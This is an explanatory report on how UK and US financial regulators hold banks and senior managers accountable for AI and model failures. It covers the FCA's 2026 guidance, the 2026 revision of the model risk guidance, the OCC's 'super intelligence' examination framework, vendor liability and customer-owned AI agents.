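"Reasonable steps" are easiest to identify near the top of the table, where a person still makes each decision and a manager can supervise that person. Further down, the manager has to supervise an arrangement of systems and the staff who watch them. Suppose an observed system makes 600 decisions an hour, a fault makes 5% of them wrong, and the employee watching notices after four hours, when the system has made 120 wrong decisions. If the system had to pause for a check after every 500 decisions, and the first check found the fault, it would make 25 wrong decisions. The manager's most important step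 would be to set that limit before the system started.

A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the senior managers regime would remain unchanged, though the law firm expected clarification for autonomous AI. One of the Mills Review's seven recommendations is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory framework to it. This implies that rules that work when AI assists people may need to change when it acts alone.

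Another recommendation concerns the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between businesses that need the FCA's authorisation and those that don't. The FCA planned to review this boundary within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman. The senior managers regime applies only inside it. If a customer asks a technology company's general-purpose AI agent to move savings between banks, and the agent chooses badly, the technology company may have no approved senior manager for the FCA to question. The banks' managers could fairly say they only followed the customer's instructions.

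### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

On 19 October 2026 the FCA responded to the demand for guidance by publishing *AI in financial services* (2026). The publication collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with firms and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. The examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

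A press alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability, gaps in monitoring, and governance that lags behind the use of AI. The regime's main purpose was to make clear who answers for what, so unclear accountability is an awkward finding ten years after it began. The finding is consistent with the 2024 survey, in which most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for AI.

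Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. An article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), recommends that firms compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. Both could be right, since a manager could learn from the examples that the firm's monitoring is worse than its competitors' but still not know how much monitoring would be enough.

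The examples could still matter in a future case because a regulator judges a manager by what that person knew or should have known at the time. After October 2026, managers will find it harder to claim they did not know about a weakness the FCA has described publicly. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator had detected failings at more than 200 companies and that lawyers expected it to act through supervision and enforcement.

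The FCA followed the examples on 24 November with a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The page addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so the FCA is at least telling companies near its regulatory perimeter what it expects of them. O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that, for the firms it already regulates, the FCA emphasised communicating openly with customers.

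### Human review as a reasonable step

Reviewers' performance in the experiments weakens a defence that a senior manager accused of poor oversight might offer: that a trained employee approved every decision. A manager who has never measured how many errors the firm's reviewers catch has only someone's word that they are ready, much as Abarca did with SABIS's subcontractors.

Planted errors would give the manager better evidence of how well reviewers catch mistakes. If reviewers caught 30% of the planted errors, the manager would find it hard to defend relying on their work without further checks. If they caught 90%, the manager would have a good defence even if a serious mistake later got through.

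The basic conduct rules also require nearly all staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, so a regulator or employer could in principle blame an underwriter who approved a bad refusal, even though the manager who allowed twelve minutes for each file had far more control over the outcome. The senior managers regime helps prevent what Elish calls a moral crumple zone to the extent that regulators look at the manager's choice first, as the PRA did at TSB.

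### A model that changes every week

The regime's hardest problem with AI may be that models can change faster than banks can validate them. SABIS built one system and switched it on once, but the vendor of an AI model may update it every week. If a full validation takes six weeks, the vendor will have released six newer versions by the time it ends, and the bank will no longer be using the one its validators tested.

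According to Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators' position is that their existing rules on senior managers, model risk, outsourcing and operational resilience already apply to AI, and that firms need examples of how to apply these rules more than they need new ones. A manager therefore has to work out what would be reasonable for a particular system, and learns whether a regulator agrees only if something goes wrong.

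Freezing the version is the simplest step. The bank agrees with the vendor to keep one tested version for six months and then validates the next. In the meantime the bank goes without improvements, perhaps including security fixes, and some vendors will not keep an old version running that long.

If the bank has to accept weekly updates, it could run the same 2,000 past applications through each new version before using it and have an underwriter read the files where the decision changed. If an update changed 0.5% of decisions, the underwriter would have ten files to read, which would take five hours at half an hour each. The bank might also block any update that changes more than 1% of decisions.

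If the bank compares each version only with the previous week's, every update passes this test, yet after a year as many as 26% of the decisions (520 of the 2,000) could differ from those of the version the bank validated. The bank should also compare each update with the validated version and order a new validation once, say, 3% of decisions have changed. At 0.5% a week, that could happen after six weeks, which is as long as a validation takes. If it did, the bank would be validating all year, and its manager would have good reason to insist on a frozen version or find another vendor.

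The senior manager doesn't have to run these tests personally, but should make sure that a named person does, that the results reach someone who can block an update, and that the contract requires the vendor to notify the bank of each update. If a vendor refuses to give notice, the bank might reasonably use its model for lower-risk work, such as drafting letters that staff check, instead of lending decisions. A vendor's general promise that updates will not make the model worse should carry little weight because, like SABIS's letter, it is a statement about the future.

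### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would remove some of this uncertainty. The regulators would publish a list of steps for each type of AI system, and a manager who had taken them could not be fined if the system failed anyway. This could also benefit customers. Cautious managers may now reject a tool that would treat customers better than the present process, because they would answer personally for the tool's mistakes while nobody asks them about the errors of the old process. The list would also help managers persuade a reluctant finance director to pay for tests.

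Before its migration, TSB had contracts that met the outsourcing rules, a checklist for every part of the programme, a virtual data room full of evidence and more than 40 reports from outside consultants. A safe harbour based on documentation might well have protected Abarca, even though nobody had established whether SABIS was ready. A list of required documents would also become outdated quickly, and vendors would design their assurances to fit it.

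Under British money laundering law, industry bodies write guidance, the Treasury approves it, and a regulator or court deciding whether a firm broke the rules must consider whether the firm followed it. Following it helps a firm's defence but does not guarantee its success. Similar guidance for AI could require firms to follow procedures and also to show results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught or the number of decisions that changed since the last validation. A manager would then need evidence that the controls worked, and would have some assurance that a regulator or court would take it into account.

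### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

Even a bank with diligent managers cannot properly inspect a large cloud company on its own. Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for the services that supplier provides to financial firms. Their rules took effect in January 2025 and require designated suppliers to test their resilience, report serious incidents and manage risks, including those from changes to their systems.

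The regime existed for some time before it covered any company. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had made no progress on designating a major AI or cloud provider, and asked it to do so by the end of the year. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026. By October it had designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

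All four are included as cloud providers, although some also sell access to AI models. Direct supervision should make it less likely that a fault at one of them stops many banks from working at once, and it may give managers better information than they could obtain alone. It does much less to prevent wrong decisions, because a model can refuse good borrowers even when the cloud service hosting it runs perfectly. The vendor of a credit score used by a few dozen lenders is probably too small to threaten financial stability, so regulators still get answers about it mainly through the senior manager at each bank that buys the score.

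## United States supervisors' guidance on models and AI

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the EU AI Act, and American banks, unlike British ones, do not have to keep a record of which executive is responsible for what. US supervisors have relied largely on guidance, which describes good practice but is not law. For fifteen years the main document was the model risk management guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. In April 2026 they replaced it with a looser version that covers fewer systems and leaves out generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate guide to AI.

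### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) that banks were using more and more models by 2011, partly because of changes to the capital rules. American Banker's opinion essay *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* puts more weight on the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks trusted risk models that underestimated how many investments could lose value together, and too few people were in a position to object.

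The guidance centred on "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have no incentive to challenge a model if their bonuses rise with the number of loans, and they lack the competence if they cannot follow the mathematics. TD Bank's validators seem to have lacked influence, since the bank was slow to act on their advice.

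In practice, a bank kept an inventory of its models, had each model tested by people who had not built it, monitored the results and reviewed each model at least once a year. The board or its delegates approved the policies and reviewed them annually. Vendor models needed the same care. The bank was supposed to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, validate the model independently and plan for losing the vendor. At Dana Ruiz's bank, validators would have asked the credit-score vendor for its test results and compared the scores with how the bank's own borrowers repaid.

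The guidance was formally non-binding, but it tied its advice to "supervisory expectations", so a bank that departed from it risked an examiner's criticism. According to American Banker, GAO concluded that the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017 for banks with at least $1 billion in assets and for smaller ones that relied heavily on models. The guidance defined a model so broadly that a bank unsure about a tool was safer treating it as one.

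### The April 2026 replacement

The three agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13 and the Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2. The table draws mainly on Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Nearly any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Only "complex" methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
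| Size of bank | No threshold at the OCC or Federal Reserve | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Validators' independence | Detailed advice, including on pay | "Sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
| The board | Approves policies and reviews them annually | No specific duties |
| Vendors' models | Evidence from the vendor, validation, a contingency plan | Understanding, validation and monitoring; no explicit contingency plan |
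| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Failure to follow it | Could draw criticism | "Will not result in supervisory criticism" |

The last row has an exception. A footnote to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its lending model can no longer object simply because the guidance recommends validation, but has to argue that the omission broke a law or was unsafe or unsound.

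The OCC argued in its news release (2026) that the change would reduce unnecessary burden and promote examinations based on risk. A hypothetical example shows why that could be sensible. Suppose a bank has 1,000 models and spends 80 hours a year reviewing each, for a total of 80,000 hours, or about 44 full-time validators. If 700 of the models hardly matter and need only an eight-hour check, the total falls to 29,600 hours, or about 16 validators. The other 28 could examine the important models more thoroughly, which would help with the shortage of skilled staff, but the guidance would not stop the bank from dismissing them instead.

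Under the guidance, a model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank with $20 billion of loans might use one model for $4,000 loans to 10,000 people, which total $40 million, or 0.2% of its lending. A fault that wrongly refused several hundred applicants would matter a great deal to them but barely affect the bank's finances. The guidance leaves the bank to decide whether the model's purpose still makes it material.

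### Whether the guidance would reach Wells Fargo's error

The new definition also excludes "simple arithmetic calculations" and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind its design or use. The calculation behind Wells Fargo's inflated legal fee is a fairly clear example of what the definition excludes, because the mistake was apparently one of simple addition.

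But the fee was only one input to the decision on whether to modify a mortgage. If a tool like this also estimated how likely the borrower was to default again, that estimate could make the tool a model. Validators would then have a reason to check its inputs, including the fee. A bank that wanted to limit its work could instead classify the fee calculation as a separate program and validate only the estimate.

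The 2011 guidance might have covered the whole tool, because its definition of a model included "mathematical" techniques. If it did, annual reviews would have given the bank about seven chances to find the fault between 2011 and April 2018. If each review independently had a 30% chance of finding it, the probability that at least one would do so was 92% (1 − 0.7⁷). With a review every three years, the bank would have had two chances, and the probability would have been 51%. But if reviewers repeated the same test on the same kind of file, the extra reviews would add little, and the probability could stay near 30%.

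The older guidance was in force for nearly all the time the error lasted and did not prevent it. Wells Fargo knew about the inflated fees from 2013, so it failed mainly in judging their effect and checking the correction. The narrower definition therefore removes a safeguard that had not worked in this case. The change could still do harm elsewhere, because a manager who wants to skip testing a rule-based program can now point out that it is not a model.

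Software for reporting large cash transactions had lost this protection earlier, when the agencies said in a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems that programs adding up cash transactions for these reports were not models. An American bank that was missing a transaction code, as Commonwealth Bank was, would therefore have found little help in the model guidance of either period.

Transaction monitoring like TD's is harder to classify. Its scenarios were fixed rules, but the bank adjusted their thresholds with a statistical method, so their use arguably rested on a theory. The 2021 statement left the classification to each bank. The agencies withdrew that statement in April, and the new definition doesn't clearly settle the question.

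The agencies expect a bank's general risk management to determine how it governs software outside the definition, and the laws on unfair practices still apply. The CFPB penalized Wells Fargo for harming borrowers and did not need to show that the bank had used a model.

### One decision under two sets of controls

Because the guidance excludes generative AI and agents, it can cover only part of a loan decision. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to read applicants' payslips and a conventional model to estimate the risk of default. The agent misreads a monthly income of $4,300 as $3,400, which raises the estimated risk from 6.8% to 9.1%, above the bank's 8% limit. The guidance covers the model, which worked as its validators found it would, but not the agent whose error caused the refusal.

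A thorough validator might still find the problem, because input quality is part of a model's risk under the guidance. But the validator would need to compare the agent's figures with the original payslips, because testing the model on the figures already in the bank's database would not reveal it.

Small errors add up when several agents work in sequence. If each of five agents handles 98% of cases correctly and nobody corrects the mistakes, about 90% of cases come out right (0.98⁵). The essay in American Banker raises this concern and notes that the 2011 guidance gave each model an owner and an independent validator, while a chain of agents may have no single owner.

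The agencies said they excluded these technologies because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, states that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". An OCC risk report repeated the plan in May, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). No title in the OCC's list of bulletins up to 2 December 2026 matches such a request.

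### AI questions in routine examinations

Examiners started asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. By June 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing it in every routine examination, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners ask what limits a bank has placed on its AI, how people review the output, and whether staff can shut a system down in an emergency. They also ask which people or roles have the power to step in and what the backup plan is.

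A bank must also explain whether its AI vendors and their subcontractors meet standards comparable to its own, and how it would leave a vendor whose system had been compromised. Examiners ask whether AI tools use information they were not authorised to access.

So far the agencies have treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and have not required particular practices. The questions could still show a bank that it has an accountability gap, for example if it cannot name the person who would switch off its lending agent. It is less certain whether the bank would then have to appoint someone. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

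### Who answers for a vendor's mistakes

The agencies' current guidance on vendors dates from 2023. It covers the whole relationship, including planning, due diligence, the contract, monitoring and termination, and the bank remains responsible for the outsourced work throughout. Customers and supervisors can therefore hold the bank accountable, but the bank may recover very little from the vendor that caused the harm.

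American Banker's essay describes vendor contracts that cap liability at 12 months of fees. Suppose a bank pays a vendor $240,000 a year for a model that harms 400 customers, and compensating each one costs $24,000, the average for the Wells Fargo mortgage accounts. The bank owes $9.6 million and can recover at most $240,000, or 2.5%, under the contract. Insurance may not cover the rest, because standard policy wording has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026.

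A cap this low gives the vendor little financial reason to prevent rare but expensive faults. A large bank might negotiate a higher one, but a small bank often has to accept the vendor's terms. In a 2025 request for information, the OCC asked community banks about their difficulties with contracts, fees, oversight and due diligence.

The industry also wanted changes. In May 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association held a roundtable with banks, AI and cloud companies, and current and former agency staff (Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026)). Its report, published jointly with groups representing community banks and fintech companies, proposed reforms to the guidance and to supervisors' expectations (Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026)).

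The OCC proposed new third-party guidance in Bulletin 2026-46 on 11 September. The same day, it published an interagency statement on supervising core providers, the companies that run basic account systems for community banks. On 13 November it extended the comment period for the proposal, so the 2023 guidance remains in place for now.

### The framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence". The term comes from an executive order and replaces "artificial intelligence", so it also covers ordinary AI systems. The OCC (2026) notes that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

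The framework groups 16 components under six pillars:

| Pillar | What an examiner considers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong |
| Control | What could prevent improper or unsafe actions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it |
| Resilience | How the bank would contain a failure, recover and put things right |
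| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential harm increases. A bank may grade a use of AI by its consequences, the degree of human oversight and how much power to act the bank gives the software (which the OCC calls "transfer of agency"), rather than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

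Bank of America's fraud filter would rank high on this scale because it could deny claims and freeze people's benefits, even though its rules were simple. A refund months later does not undo an eviction, so other factors in the framework, including reversibility and the effect on customers, also support a high ranking.

This approach fits the cases better than the April guidance, which excludes some software because it is simple. The two documents have different purposes, and simple arithmetic does not need statistical validation. Together, though, they may leave some software uncovered. The OCC considers the November framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI, so a program like Wells Fargo's fee calculation could be too simple for the April guidance and not clearly AI under the November framework. Examiners would have to review it through their ordinary work on compliance and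 operational risk.

The framework distinguishes between having a person approve an output before the bank uses it and having a person monitor a system while it runs. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that in the second arrangement, "human-on-the-loop", the person must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An employee who monitors 600 lending decisions an hour has six seconds for each, which is hardly enough to intervene in any one of them, but could still stop the whole system after noticing a pattern. The framework ties the level of human involvement to both the volume and the consequences of the decisions.

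The guidance on monitoring says banks may track both a model's average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This would help with another common failure, in which a model works well overall but wrongly refuses a small group.

The framework treats vendor risk as part of assurance, alongside testing and internal audit, so an examiner would ask what evidence the bank has about the vendor's system. Under the framework, reliance on third-party or continuously updated models may change how often a bank needs to test them and how independent the testers should be. This acknowledges the problem of a vendor that updates its model every week, but leaves the bank to choose how often to test.

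The board and senior management may identify responsible executives and an owner for each use of AI to establish accountability, but the framework does not require them to. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that banks do not have to assess themselves against the framework and that it creates no enforceable standards. An examiner can ask who owns an agent, but a bank without an answer has not violated the framework. Many banks will probably still prepare for the questions, since the OCC has published them.

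### When the customer brings the agent

Banks also have to deal with AI agents that their customers use. The framework covers these under operational resilience, as external agents that interact with a bank through channels such as its website or app. It suggests that a bank may plan how to detect, contain and recover from these agents' failures.

This belongs with resilience because a fault in a shared agent can affect many customers at once. If 20,000 customers use the same agent and a bad update makes it move $5,000 from each account within an hour, $100 million leaves the bank. The bank did not choose the agent, has no contract with its maker and cannot test the update in advance. It could still limit automated transfers, delay first payments to new recipients or block the agent when withdrawals suddenly rise. However, a bank might also call a sound agent unsafe to avoid losing deposits.

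Stopping the agent does not determine who pays for mistakes it has already made. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find the best savings rate, and it sends $9,000 to a fraudulent website. The bank sees a valid login and an ordinary transfer. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, a transfer is generally not unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Regulators wrote that rule with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies to software that misunderstands an instruction. If it applies the same way, the bank owes the customer nothing, and the customer has to seek the money from the agent's maker, whose terms of service may exclude the loss.

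### Flexible guidance and weaker criticism

The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance because it left room for responsible innovation. American Banker's essay partly agrees. It argues that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful projects, so the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit. But it criticizes them for removing it without a replacement. Examiners would still ask how a bank challenged its AI, and banks would have to guess what answer was good enough.

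The November framework has since partly addressed that complaint by setting out what examiners may ask about, but it doesn't specify what would be good enough. Harker (2026) is less concerned, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. That is plausible for a bank that validates its models and responds to criticism. But TD promised the OCC new monitoring scenarios for years and never introduced them, so the strength of those tools depends on what an examiner can do after a bank fails to act.

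Those powers are also changing. On 27 August 2026 the OCC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and "matters requiring attention", which are formal demands that a bank correct a weakness. It also revised its enforcement manuals and proposed another rule on such demands for violations of law. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

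A higher bar could help keep validators on important models, since an examiner who objects to a late review of a trivial model can draw them away. But under the April guidance, examiners already cannot criticize a bank for ignoring its advice, and can act only on legal violations and unsafe practices. If regulators also make those harder to establish, an examiner may find an untested lending model and have no formal way to make the bank test it. This is most likely where the model harms customers rather than the bank's own finances.

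Oversight of fair lending has weakened in particular. In April the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance, and in July the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. The November framework states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but those obligations are now narrower for consumer loans other than mortgages. A federal examiner may therefore not object if a bank's model refuses one group more often without the bank intending it, unless the examiner finds another fault in the model.
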